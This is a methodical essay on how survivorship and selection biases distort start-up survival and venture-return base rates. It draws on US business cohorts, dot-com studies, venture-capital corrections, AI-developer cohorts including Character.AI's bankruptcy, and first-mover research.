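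Fairlie and colleagues present their results as less optimistic than the official figure of about 50%. The difference is large for the full cohort. For the narrower cohort, the gap between 45% and 50% may be partly due to the official figure counting establishments instead of firms. The Census Bureau's count of firms gives a similar five-year survival rate, 46%, even though it leaves out businesses without staff.

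A founding cohort drawn from payroll data can start too late. A business that opens in 2001 and hires its first employee in 2004 appears in that data as a 2004 start-up. In the linked records, about a fifth of firms hiring their first employee had already been operating without employees. An analyst with only payroll records can't adjust for this, because those records don't show how old each company was when it first hired.

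Linking errors may push the estimate in the opposite direction. If a business changes its legal form when it starts hiring, the researchers may fail to connect its two records and count one continuing business as a closure and a new start. The researchers also do not distinguish failures from other closures, so an owner who closes a business to take a better job counts the same as one who goes bankrupt.

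Counting only survivors can make average employment appear to grow when it is falling across the whole cohort. In Fairlie and colleagues' data, surviving start-ups had an average of 1.3 employees after one year and 1.9 after five. When closed start-ups are counted as having no employees, the average falls from 0.74 to 0.63 over the same period.

### Dot-com companies and the 90% guess

National data mix restaurants and building firms with technology companies. The dot-com boom of the late 1990s is a closer precedent for AI developers, because investors then also put large sums into young companies built on a new technology.

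Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, studied internet start-ups that had sent business proposals to a single venture capital firm between 1998 and 2002. They tracked the companies through 2004. Companies did not need to have raised money or gone public to be included, which avoids the most obvious source of survivorship bias. Nearly half survived five years, compared with about two-thirds of new manufacturers in research the paper cites. However, dot-com survival matched or exceeded that of companies in the early years of other new industries.

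VentureBeat reports that people typically guess that 90% of dot-com companies failed. Goldfarb and colleagues link this overestimate to media accounts of individual collapses, which did not represent internet companies as a whole.

VentureBeat also reports a five-year survival rate of 48%, from an article by Goldfarb, Kirsch and Tim Laseter. It describes the evidence as a random sample of dot-coms that received venture capital in 1999. This differs from the sample in the 2006 paper, which consisted of companies that had asked one investor for money over about five years, whether or not anyone funded them. A survival rate for funded companies would not apply to a company still looking for its first investor.

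The misdescription probably changes the number very little here, because Goldfarb and colleagues found that companies with venture capital or other private funding were as likely to survive as the rest. This is surprising, since investors try to pick the best companies and then give them money and advice. The researchers suggest that a popular strategy called "Get Big Fast" cancelled out these advantages. Investors pushed companies to spend heavily on rapid growth because they believed the first large company in a market would dominate it, which was a mistake for most internet businesses. The researchers also suggest that the strategy discouraged smaller competitors from starting, which would have helped the companies that did start to survive. If so, the survival rate of half is partly a product of that boom and may not carry over to one with many more entrants.

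The sample leaves out companies that closed before approaching an investor and those that never wanted one. Only companies founded before 2000 could have a full five-year record by the end of 2004, so the estimate is less informative about those that started after the crash. The sample also comes from one investor's mail, which might be unusual, although earlier work by Goldfarb, Kirsch and Pfarrer found that the companies were representative of internet start-ups in general.

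Whether companies survived had little to do with how much investors lost. The NASDAQ share index fell 77%, from 5,132 in March 2000 to 1,185 in September 2002, but Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that widespread closures did not cause the loss of wealth. A company can stay in business for years after its shares lose 95% of their value, and one that closes early may have lost its investors very little money.

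Even investors' results depended on when they invested. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a study by Hendershott of more than 435 dot-com companies with venture funding. It found that each dollar invested between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001, and that almost all of the gain came from a handful of companies that investors had backed by 1997. The survival rate of dot-com companies can therefore help forecast whether an AI company will exist in five years, but it is little help in forecasting what its shares will be worth.

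### Venture returns when most valuations are missing

Estimating returns is harder than counting closures, because a start-up is more likely to get a new valuation after its value has risen. A struggling start-up may go for years without one. Cochrane (2005) corrected for these missing valuations in *The risk and return of venture capital*.

In Cochrane's extreme example of the problem, every start-up goes public as soon as its value has grown tenfold. Every recorded return is then a tenfold gain, however badly the other start-ups are doing. We can infer the threshold for going public from these returns, but not how start-ups perform in general. For that, we need to know how many start-ups reach the threshold at each age.

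Two invented groups show why this works. In the steady group, a typical start-up's value grows by 65% a year and the others do much the same. In the volatile group, the typical start-up does not grow at all, but some soar while others collapse. (The logarithm of value has a yearly mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12 in the steady group, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.9 in the volatile one.)

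| Share of start-ups worth at least ten times their initial value | Steady group | Volatile group |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 0% | 0.5% |
| After four years | 10% | 10% |
| After eight years | Nearly 100% | 18% |

An analyst who looked only at year four could not tell the steady group from the volatile group. Over eight years, the steady group produces no successes at first and then many in quick succession, while the volatile group produces a few at a time throughout. Cochrane's data resemble the volatile group, with new financing, listings, acquisitions and closures occurring gradually over many years. This implies that typical growth is low and that outcomes vary enormously.

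The full method allows for closures and replaces the fixed threshold with a gradual one:

1. Treat each financing round as an investment of $1.
2. Every three months, let its value change by an amount that depends on interest rates, the stock market and a random shock.
3. Calculate the chance that the start-up gets a new valuation, which rises with its value V according to the formula 1/(1 + e^(−a(ln V − b))). The chance is one half when ln V equals b, and a larger a makes it rise more sharply around that point.
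4. Calculate the chance that the start-up closes, which is highest at the lowest values and falls to zero at a value k.
5. Carry the remaining start-ups into the next quarter and repeat. Those still private when the data end are right-censored.
6. Find the values of a, b, k and the growth terms that make the observed returns, closures and continuing start-ups most probable.

| Measure | Recorded returns only | After correction |
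|---|---|---|
| Mean arithmetic return | 698% | 59% |
| Standard deviation of arithmetic returns | 3,282% | 107% |
| Mean log return | 108% | 15% |

The arithmetic return is the ordinary percentage gain, and a few huge successes can dominate its average. The log return is the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial value, and its average is a better guide to a typical investment. A log return of 15% a year means the typical investment grows by about 16% a year. The recorded and corrected returns aren't fully comparable, because the recorded returns cover the whole period up to a listing or purchase, while the corrected log return is a yearly rate. Some of the fall therefore comes from the change of period rather than from correcting for the missing start-ups.

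An average gain of 59% is possible even if most investments do not do well. If the mean log return is zero and its standard deviation is 100%, the typical investment only keeps its value, but the average gain is 65% because a few investments grow so much. Cochrane compares venture investments to options, which offer a small chance of a huge payoff. Investors in venture funds receive less than these figures because funds often charge 2–3% a year and keep 20–30% of the profits.

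The correction relies on assumptions about how a start-up's value changes and how that value affects its chance of getting a new valuation. Cochrane got qualitatively similar results when he treated every start-up still private in June 2000 as worthless, and when he left out all data after 1997, which removes the peak of the internet boom. He also cites a study of 148 venture funds that had already paid out everything they held, so no valuations were missing. Those funds had a mean log return of 13.4% a year, close to the corrected 15%.

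Peng (2001) corrected the same basic data differently and found an average return of 55% a year, compared with Cochrane's 15%. Peng filled in unobserved values and gave extra weight to some companies to make up for those still private. The direction of the bias is clear, but its size depends heavily on how the analyst models start-ups with no recent valuation. Neither estimate covers start-ups that never raised venture capital, so both are too selective to serve as base rates for a founder who has yet to find an investor.

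### A test set with too many successes

A sample can include many failures and still give the wrong base rate. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could predict which founders would succeed from their education and careers. Success meant a sale or stock-market listing at a valuation above $500 million, or raising more than $500 million. Of the 9,000 founders in the data, 810 (9%) succeeded. The researchers put the real rate for comparable start-ups at 1.9%, but they deliberately included a larger share of successes because a test with very few gives unstable results.

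GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the best overall score. Of the founders it picked, 29.1% had succeeded, and its picks included 16.2% of all the successful founders. These two figures imply that it also picked about 3.9% of the unsuccessful founders. In reality, a founder it picks would have less than a 29% chance of success, because unsuccessful founders are much more common than in the test. The table applies the 16.2% and 3.9% rates to 10,000 founders.

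| | At the test's 9% success rate | At the real 1.9% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successful founders | 900 | 190 |
| Successful founders picked | 146 | 31 |
| Unsuccessful founders | 9,100 | 9,810 |
| Unsuccessful founders picked | 355 | 383 |
| Share of picks that succeed | 29% | 7% |

The model distinguishes successful founders from unsuccessful ones equally well in both columns. Its picks succeed far less often in the second column because successes are rarer there.

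Chen and colleagues conclude that several models outperform human investors. In the real world, 3.2% of the start-ups chosen by Y Combinator, a start-up programme, succeed by this definition, as do 5.6% of those chosen by leading venture firms. GPT-4o's 7% would still be higher. However, the researchers caution that investors choose from a different pool of companies and can't invest in every start-up they like, so the comparison may not reflect the gap in practice.

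The sample also appears to overrepresent successful start-ups. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 45,000 comparable US start-ups raised money between 2010 and 2018, and they call their sample representative because it includes about a fifth of them. If 1.9% of the 45,000 succeeded, or about 855, the sample would contain almost all of the successes but less than a fifth of the other start-ups.

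Chen and colleagues seem to leave out moderate successes. They classify a start-up as unsuccessful if it initially raised between $100,000 and $4 million and had no sale, listing or substantial further funding within eight years. A start-up that sold for $100 million in its fifth year is neither a success nor a failure by their definitions. Leaving out such cases probably makes the test easier than an investor's real choice. If so, even 7% is too high.

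### Comparing young cohorts with older ones

Chen and colleagues also warn that a start-up founded in 2017 has had less time to succeed than one founded in 2012, and may count as unsuccessful for that reason alone. This can make a recent cohort look much worse than earlier ones.

*The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026), from SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups close, states that only 24% of companies that raised a seed round (an early investment from outside backers) of at least $1 million in 2023 "made it past seed". It gives a historical rate of 55% or higher through 2020. The report names no source for either figure and does not state how long each group had to progress. Most of the report draws on closures that SimpleClosure handled, but those records leave out companies that raised more money and stayed open, so they could not have produced these percentages, which presumably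 come from another company's funding data.

If both figures describe where companies stood in mid-2026, the 2023 group had about three years to raise their next round and the 2020 group had about six. Suppose no company raises its next round in the first year, and 15% of those still at the seed stage do so in each later year. Then 1 − 0.85², or 28%, have raised it after three years, and 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%, after six. Two groups that progressed at the same rate would therefore show a gap almost as large as the one SimpleClosure reports.

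There may still have been a real decline. SimpleClosure reports that investments of $100 million or more made up 87.5% of the money invested in US start-ups in the first half of 2026, and that investors now expect faster growth from young companies. The share of 2020 companies that had raised their next round by 2023 would show whether there was a decline. A share of about 28% would mean little has changed, while one closer to 50% would mean later companies are finding it much harder to raise their next round.

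The 24% figure is also not a survival rate. Some of the other 76% have closed, but others may be profitable without further investment, may have found a buyer or may still be looking for money. The official tables avoid both problems by counting closures and comparing cohorts at the same age. For example, Florida's figures of 45.2% for the 2021 cohort and 49.4% for the 2020 cohort both describe businesses after five years.

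## What became of AI developers founded in the same years?

A November 2022 list of language-model developers included four start-ups, at least three of which were still independent in 2026. The status of the fourth, AI21 Labs, is unconfirmed. The survival rate falls if the cohort includes developers missing from the list, such as Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. With only four companies, reclassifying one changes the rate by 25 percentage points.

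### A cohort from a 2022 list

This cohort consists of independent companies that had announced their own large general-purpose model by the end of 2022. A list from that time is a better source than today's league tables, because its compilers could not know which companies would do well. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Yandex were established technology companies, and BigScience, EleutherAI and Tsinghua University were research groups or universities. The other four, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI, make up the cohort.

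The list of 12 organisations is incomplete, because Liang and colleagues could test only models they had access to. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), a catalogue of AI models, datasets and applications, covered 63 organisations by March 2023. Many would not qualify, since the catalogue includes large companies and developers of music and genome models, but the shorter list probably missed some start-ups that would.

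The table therefore also includes five other well-known start-ups of the period and shows whether each meets the rule. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) dates AI21's first large model to August 2021 and Anthropic's to December 2021.

| Company | Founded | First large model of its own | Meets the rule? | Latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2020 | Yes, on the 2022 list | Independent, late 2026 |
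| AI21 Labs | 2017 | August 2021 | Yes, on the 2022 list | Unconfirmed |
| Cohere | 2019 | By June 2022 | Yes, on the 2022 list | Independent, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | December 2021 | Yes, on the 2022 list | Independent, late 2026 |
| Character.AI | 2021 | September 2022 | Yes, but not on the list | Deal with Google, August 2024; bankruptcy filing, October 2026 |
| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | 2022 | Yes, but not on the list | Unconfirmed |
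| Adept | 2022 | September 2022 | Borderline: its model operated other software | Deal with Amazon, June 2024 |
| Stability AI | 2019 | August 2022 | Borderline: its model generated images | Unconfirmed |
| Inflection | 2022 | 2023 | No, too late | Deal with Microsoft, March 2024 |

All three deals in the table are hire-and-license deals.

Survival for the four listed companies is measured from November 2022, not from founding. By then OpenAI was almost seven years old, AI21 about five, Cohere about three and Anthropic nearly two. The result is a survival rate over roughly four years, conditional on a company having already built a large model. It excludes start-ups that ran out of money before finishing one, so it would be too optimistic for a founder who has not yet trained a model.

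Dropping the companies whose status is unconfirmed would overstate survival if obscure companies are more likely to have closed. It is safer to calculate the survival rate twice, first counting all the unconfirmed companies as survivors and then counting them all as closed.

| Group | Still independent, with no hire-and-license deal or bankruptcy | Still operating in some form |
|---|---|---|
| The four start-ups on the 2022 list | 3 or 4 of 4 | 3 or 4 of 4 |
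| Those four, Character.AI and Aleph Alpha | 3 to 5 of 6 | 4 to 6 of 6 |
| Those six, Adept and Stability AI | 3 to 6 of 8 | 4 to 8 of 8 |

The results range from 38% to 100%. Four companies are too few for a reliable rate, even if there were no doubt about status or definition. If they were a random sample and three survived, the 95% confidence interval for the true survival rate would be about 19% to 99%. Their outcomes are also linked, because they compete for the same customers and depend on the same investors' enthusiasm for AI.

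The larger groups have a different weakness. Their five extra companies were included because people still remember them, and Character.AI, Adept and Inflection are memorable partly because of how their independence ended. A little-known start-up that trained a model in 2022 and has sold it quietly ever since would be easy to overlook. Adding companies from memory can therefore introduce a bias toward failures that the original sample did not have.

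### Today's developers traced backwards

An analyst who starts from a current list of companies gets a much simpler answer. *AI Startup Survival Tracker* (Vijayaraghavan, 2026) rated 24 AI companies as "Thriving" in May 2026, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, which all develop general-purpose language models. Mistral and xAI started in 2023, so only the other three had a model by the end of 2022. All three survived, but a company had to survive to be rated "Thriving". The same website lists Character.AI and Adept under a different heading.

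Early access to capital does not guarantee that a developer will survive. All five companies on the current list have raised large sums, but Character.AI also raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021 and opened the service to the public in 2022. In August 2024 Google hired the founders and licensed the technology. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) calls this a "unique route" to acquiring the company, which stayed in business under other management.

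Character.AI lost money from 2024 through August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that Koebler took from a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, plus $2.5 million a month on staff. Revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, which was less than even the 2026 computing bill.

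To reduce its losses, the company introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, cut staff, and moved to cheaper chips. It also stopped developing its own foundation models (large general-purpose models trained from scratch) and adapted models that other developers had released for anyone to use. In August 2026 it was still losing $8–9 million a month, and many employees had left because they doubted the company would last.

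On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US court process that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. It blamed high costs, regulators' attention and possible liabilities from lawsuits. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that families had sued over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. Koebler reports that the company described its business as unsustainable even without the lawsuits, so the case may be relevant to developers that don't face similar suits.

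Character.ai's platform stayed online, but the company wrote in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward. The court approved rules for the sale on 4 November (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform, brand and AI models with a bid of just over $32 million. Disney won a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Both sales need approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

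Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that the winning bidder is a company that a venture fund set up in November, and that $24.7 million of its bid is in cash. The buyer plans to keep the platform running, but under-18s' accounts will not transfer. State attorneys general say these make up more than 2.1 million of the over 21 million US accounts, so the service would lose about a tenth of its US accounts.

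The two bids come to about 5% of the 2023 valuation. Investors may have lost less than 95% of their money, because that figure leaves out whatever they received from the Google deal in 2024. A hire-and-license deal can pay investors long before the company fails.

Whether Character.AI survived depends on when the analyst checks and what counts as survival.

| Definition of survival | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Early December 2026 | After the planned sale |
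|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product is still available | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The original company runs it | Yes | Yes | Yes, under court supervision | No |
| The company has not filed for bankruptcy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The founders lead the company | Yes | No | No | No |
| The company develops its own foundation models | Yes | Unclear | No | No |

Character.AI lasted 23 months from its platform's public release in September 2022 if its end was the founders' departure, or 49 months if its end was the bankruptcy filing. If it ends only when the product disappears, it has not ended yet and would be right-censored in a survival analysis.

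Public signals gave little warning of the filing. Vijayaraghavan's tracker scores companies on signs such as whether the website works, whether the company is hiring and whether it is in the news. In May 2026, five months before the filing, Character.AI scored 76.9 out of 100, up from 66.7 the week before and higher than most of the companies the tracker rated "Healthy".

### Deals, mergers and changes of business

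Databases record an ordinary acquisition as a purchase. In a hire-and-license deal, the start-up keeps its product, remaining staff and debts, and it stays in company registers, so an analyst who relies on those registers will count it as a survivor. That is reasonable for a customer who wants to know whether a service will stay online, but misleading for a forecaster who wants to know whether an independent team will still be building competitive models.

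The number of survivors depends on whether hire-and-license deals count as endings. At the end of 2025, before the bankruptcy, at most six of the eight companies in the largest group were still independent if Amazon's deal with Adept and Google's with Character.AI count as endings, and at most eight if they do not. Microsoft's deal with Inflection does not affect either figure, because Inflection announced its first model too late to be in the cohort.

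A company can also fit more than one outcome category. Vijayaraghavan records that Google hired the founding team of Windsurf, a coding start-up formerly called Codeium, in a $2.4 billion deal in July 2025, and that another AI company, Cognition, acquired the rest. A simple rule is to classify each company by the first event that ended its independence and note later events separately, so Windsurf would count as a hire-and-license deal. Without such a rule, one analyst might record Windsurf as an acquisition and another might count it twice.

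SimpleClosure cites PitchBook figures showing that "acquihires" (deals done mainly to obtain staff) of AI and machine-learning companies rose from 181 in 2024 to 322 in 2025. The term also covers purchases of whole companies, so the figures do not show how many were hire-and-license deals. They suggest, however, that a survival rate based only on closures will count as survivors many companies that no longer operate independently.

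Mergers raise a similar problem. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. xAI was founded in 2023, so this does not affect the 2022 cohort. In a cohort of 2023 start-ups, however, xAI would count as ended for a forecast about independence and as continuing for a forecast about its models. Vijayaraghavan's ratings mix these two criteria. In May 2026, three months after the merger, the tracker listed xAI as "Thriving". It listed Character.AI as "Pivoted / Absorbed", although no one had bought it. The tracker uses that category for companies whose brand has gone, but in December bidders competed for assets that included the Character.AI brand.

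A change of business is the hardest kind of ending to put a date on, because no transaction marks it. Character.AI confirmed in a court declaration that it had stopped developing foundation models by October 2026, but it did not say when it made that decision. Since the cohort was defined as developers with a large model of their own, Character.AI may have dropped out well before it went bankrupt.

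### PitchBook's 97.1% survival rate

Larger datasets avoid judging an industry by a handful of companies, but those available for AI do not follow start-ups from founding. *The State of Consumer AI* (Bellomo and Waldock, 2026), a report by the investment-data company PitchBook, gives a survival rate of 97.1% for consumer-AI companies at Series B. A Series B round usually comes after a seed round and a Series A, so this rate leaves out companies that never got that far. The failure rate was 16.1% at the seed stage, 2.9% at Series B and 1% at Series D or later.

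The late start is appropriate for an investor choosing among companies raising a Series B. Bellomo and Waldock use the figure this way, recommending Series B as the point at which investors can be most confident. Even the 84% survival rate at seed is measured from too late a point to apply to a founder who has an idea but no funding.

The report does not define failure or state how long PitchBook followed the companies. If the average follow-up was two years, a 2.9% failure rate means about 1.5% failed each year, and 86% would survive ten years at that rate. If it was five years, about 0.6% failed each year and 94% would survive ten years. Both projections assume the annual failure rate stays constant, but many recently funded companies may still be spending the money they raised. A company bought at a low price may also count as a survivor, which could matter a great deal because acquisitions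 of consumer-AI companies nearly doubled from 25 in 2024 to 49 in 2025.

PitchBook's category also covers much more than AI developers. Its list of leading consumer-AI companies includes the financial app Revolut and the video game maker Epic Games. The data run to 3 March 2026, so they don't include Character.AI's later bankruptcy.

As with the dot-com companies, survival is a poor guide to investors' results. Failed companies had received 34.8% of the seed money, twice their share of companies, because some had raised unusually large rounds. At the end of 2025, 87 consumer-AI companies had a last reported valuation of at least $1 billion, but PitchBook estimated that only 69 were still worth that much.

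### A tracker with 389 undecided cases

Vijayaraghavan's tracker covers 578 AI companies, most of them from Y Combinator. Its intended scope was start-ups funded between 2023 and 2025, so it groups companies by when they received funding rather than when they were founded. OpenAI, for example, was about eight years old when it entered the cohort. In May 2026 the tracker listed 109 companies as "Thriving" or "Healthy", 51 as "Likely Dead", 25 as "Pivoted / Absorbed" and four as "Dormant". The other 389 were on a "Watchlist" for mixed signals.

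| Treatment of the 393 Watchlist and Dormant companies | Share of companies closed |
|---|---|
| Count them all as open | 9% |
| Leave them out | 28% |
| Count them all as closed | 77% |

The 28% figure leaves out the undecided companies, so it would be correct only if they closed at the same rate as the rest. That is unlikely, because a company that has shut down or raised a large round is easier to classify than a small one with a working website and no press coverage, which is likely to end up on the Watchlist.

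Even the clear cases contain errors. The tracker rated the search company Perplexity "Likely Dead", apparently because of a headline about its chief executive discussing layoffs in general. A company called Normal has the same rating, and the articles listed beside it are about the US government shutdown. Errors also affect the "Healthy" ratings. The news listed for Eggnog, which has that rating, is about a drink on sale at Costco. About half of the "Likely Dead" ratings are more reliable because they come from Y Combinator's own records of inactive companies.

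Vijayaraghavan says the scores are for deciding what to investigate, and advises checking any company before acting on its rating. Used that way, the tracker could help an analyst build a cohort. The Y Combinator companies would be a good place to start because each belongs to a dated batch that the analyst could follow from the beginning, although they all got into a selective programme.

### Records that contain only closures

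SimpleClosure's records have the opposite gap because they include only companies that have closed. In the first half of 2026, AI companies made up 14.4% of the closures it handled, down from 17.7% two years earlier. SimpleClosure compares this with AI's 86% share of investment in US start-ups and concludes that the "AI reckoning" does not yet appear in its data.

The comparison does not show whether AI companies are less likely to close, because a few very large investments account for most of the money. Showing that would require AI's share of all the start-ups that could have closed, which SimpleClosure does not give. If AI companies were 10% of those start-ups, a 14.4% share of closures would mean they closed about 1.5 times as often as other start-ups. If they were 30%, they closed about 0.4 times as often. SimpleClosure also explains the trend inconsistently. It reports the fewest AI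 closures in its history, but attributes AI's falling share to more closures elsewhere rather than fewer in AI.

The AI companies that closed had a median age of 2.3 years, compared with 3.78 years for the others. Half of the AI companies that closed had been incorporated in 2024 or later. The 2.3-year median understates how long AI companies usually last, as the ages of recently closed companies do in any fast-growing industry.

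The service's records may also leave out companies that went through bankruptcy court, as Character.AI did, or were bought by a competitor, because such companies may never use a winding-down service. Of the AI companies it closed, 91% still had money in the bank, which suggests that many founders chose to stop before they had to.

### Do 90% of AI start-ups fail?

The claim that 90% of AI start-ups fail often appears without a starting date, a time limit or a definition of failure. Its origin is unclear. It may be an older belief about start-ups applied to AI, since people also typically guess that 90% of dot-com companies failed. About half of those companies actually lasted five years.

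None of the cohorts or datasets described so far supports the 90% figure as a closure rate. For 90% of companies to close within five years, 37% of those still open would have to close every year. In Fairlie and colleagues' full cohort of US start-ups, 67% closed within five years. Of the US business locations that opened in the year to March 1994, only 82% had closed even by 2017. In the AI data, the highest possible figure is 77%, which counts every undecided company in Vijayaraghavan's tracker as closed.

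A failure rate of 90% or more is plausible if failure means falling short of what venture investors hope for. Chen and colleagues defined success as reaching a threshold of roughly $500 million. Only 1.9% of comparable start-ups did so, which means about 98% failed by that standard. Many of those companies could still be open and profitable, so such figures do not measure the chance that an AI company will close.

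The claim that 90% fail could still prove true of the start-ups founded since 2023, most of which are too young to judge. SimpleClosure expects the current generation of AI companies to reach their outcomes over the next two to three years. For now, the 90% figure is a forecast about those companies rather than a base rate, and a forecaster who uses it should state the deadline and the kind of failure it covers.

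## Do the first companies in a new industry keep their lead?

The first company to sell a new kind of product usually loses the lead, and often leaves the market. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) identified the first seller in 36 product categories. By about 1990, 17 of these pioneers had failed and only four led their category. Earlier researchers had found that almost half of pioneers were market leaders, but their data covered only businesses that still existed.

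### Surveys of surviving businesses

Much of the earlier evidence came from two databases. PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies) covered a wide range of consumer and industrial businesses, and ASSESSOR covered packaged consumer goods. Both relied on someone at each business to report when it had entered the market. In PIMS, that person classified the business as "one of the pioneers", an early follower or a late entrant.

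Current employees may not know what happened decades ago, and once the real pioneer has gone, a successful rival can come to think of itself as the first. In PIMS, 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers, including direct competitors. As an example of how memories fade, Golder and Tellis cite 1960s magazine articles about a "pioneer in restaurant franchising". The articles were about Howard Johnson's, though most readers today would think of McDonald's.

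Pioneers appeared to have a large advantage. *First-Mover Advantages from Pioneering New Markets* (Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban, 1994) reports that PIMS pioneers had an average market share of 29%, compared with 12% for late entrants in consumer goods and 15% in industrial goods. In the ASSESSOR data, the nth brand to enter had roughly 1/√n of the pioneer's share. In a market with four brands, the pioneer would therefore have about 36% and the fourth entrant about 18%.

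### Pioneers traced through old records

Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 categories, using 450 articles and 125 books. They preferred sources from when each product was new, by writers with no stake in the company. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in the category, and counted a firm as failed when it no longer sold there under the original brand name. They could not identify a pioneer in 14 categories, such as soap and flour, because these were too old, so the performance figures cover the other 36.

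| | Databases of survivors | Golder and Tellis, surviving pioneers | Golder and Tellis, all pioneers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market share | About 30% | 19% | 10% |
| Share that led their market | Almost half | 21% (4 of 19) | 11% (4 of 36) |
| Share that had failed | Not measured | None, by definition | 47% (17 of 36) |

Counting failed pioneers as having no market share lowers their average share from 19% to 10%, which accounts for nearly half of the gap between 30% and 10%. Golder and Tellis think the rest probably arose because the surveys misidentified pioneers.

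The failure rate for pioneers was 67% in durable goods and 28% in other goods. The paper attributes the difference to faster technological change in durables. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for only five years.

The 47% figure includes large companies that dropped a product but stayed in business, so it is not a company closure rate. It also leaves out companies that pioneered products nobody wanted, because Golder and Tellis chose only well-established categories. A founder who does not yet know whether a market will develop therefore faces worse odds.

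Companies that led while a category was growing quickly did much better. These "early leaders" entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8% failed, and 53% still led around 1990. Golder and Tellis suggest that companies consider letting others pioneer a market and then entering with large resources. But the comparison does not show that this works, because it leaves out rivals that entered at the same time, spent heavily and lost. The 53% figure is therefore a base rate only for companies that already lead a growing market.

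In 1983, *Advertising Age* listed 25 brands that had led their categories in 1923, 19 of which still led. Researchers often cited the list as evidence that pioneers keep their lead, but it has the same problem because it includes only brands that were already leading in 1923. Gillette, for example, entered the safety-razor market 27 years after the first seller. More than half of the categories were food or drink, where technology may change less than in other industries.

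Later research on a broader sample found that leaders are less secure. The Advertising Research Foundation's *Key Elements of Long Term Market Leadership* describes a study of 125 categories between 1921 and 2010. Half of the leading brands lost their lead within 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product. Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb* reports that 95% of leaders keep their position from one year to the next. At that constant rate, half would lose the lead within about 14 years.

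### Who counts as a pioneer?

Robinson and colleagues object that Golder and Tellis counted companies that had barely entered the market. For example, Golder and Tellis's pioneer of light beer is Trommer's Red Letter, which a small Brooklyn brewer sold for about six weeks in 1961. Miller Lite, the first light beer with national distribution, arrived in 1975. Robinson and colleagues would count a company as an entrant only if it reached a competitive scale.

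Robinson and colleagues also define some markets more narrowly than Golder and Tellis do. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines because 3M's Thermofax came nine years earlier. Robinson and colleagues treat it as the pioneer of plain-paper copying because customers did not see coated-paper copies as a close substitute. Changes like these reclassify eight more current leaders as pioneers, which raises the number of pioneers that still lead from four to 12 of 36, or 33%.

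Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, also think Golder and Tellis misclassified Xerox. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that if researchers are allowed to divide markets finely enough, the leader of every subcategory becomes its pioneer, and no evidence could count against pioneer advantage.

Excluding a beer sold for six weeks is easier to justify than defining some of the markets so narrowly. Robinson and colleagues make Hershey a pioneer by separating chocolate bars from blocks of chocolate, and Kodak a pioneer by separating amateur cameras from professional ones. In both cases, the winner's own product defines the market. They acknowledge that industry experts did not recognise plain-paper copying as a new market when Xerox entered, so a forecaster at the time could not have used their definition.

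If a company must reach a competitive scale to count as a pioneer, its record also starts at that point rather than at launch. A company that launches first but never reaches national distribution counts as a failed attempt to enter rather than a failed pioneer, so it drops out of the calculation. The resulting rate suits a company that already sells nationally but is too optimistic for a start-up about to launch.

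Even the more generous count of 33% is below the "almost half" in the survey data. Robinson and colleagues do not recalculate the 47% failure rate, which would probably be lower under their definition. Lieberman shares the concern about missing failures, despite the disagreement over Xerox. In UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, Lieberman says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well" and that researchers still have not worked out how to account for those that disappeared.

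### Pioneers compared with early followers

Companies that enter later also fail, so the pioneers' 47% failure rate does not show that going first is a mistake. Evidence from US industrial goods suggests that pioneers may survive more often. Researchers used annual editions of a national buying guide, the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers*, to follow 167 pioneers and 267 early followers in markets that began between the 1960s and the 1980s.

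| | Pioneers | Early followers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived five years | 87% | 70% | 17 points |
| Survived ten years | 66% | 48% | 18 points |

Pioneers partly owed this advantage to a period without competitors. When the researchers measured survival from the year the pioneer first faced a rival, the difference fell to 11 points at five years and 7 points at ten. The 7-point difference could be due to chance, but pioneers still had a significant advantage when the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the companies and industries. Early followers had the best chance of surviving if they entered about two years after the pioneer.

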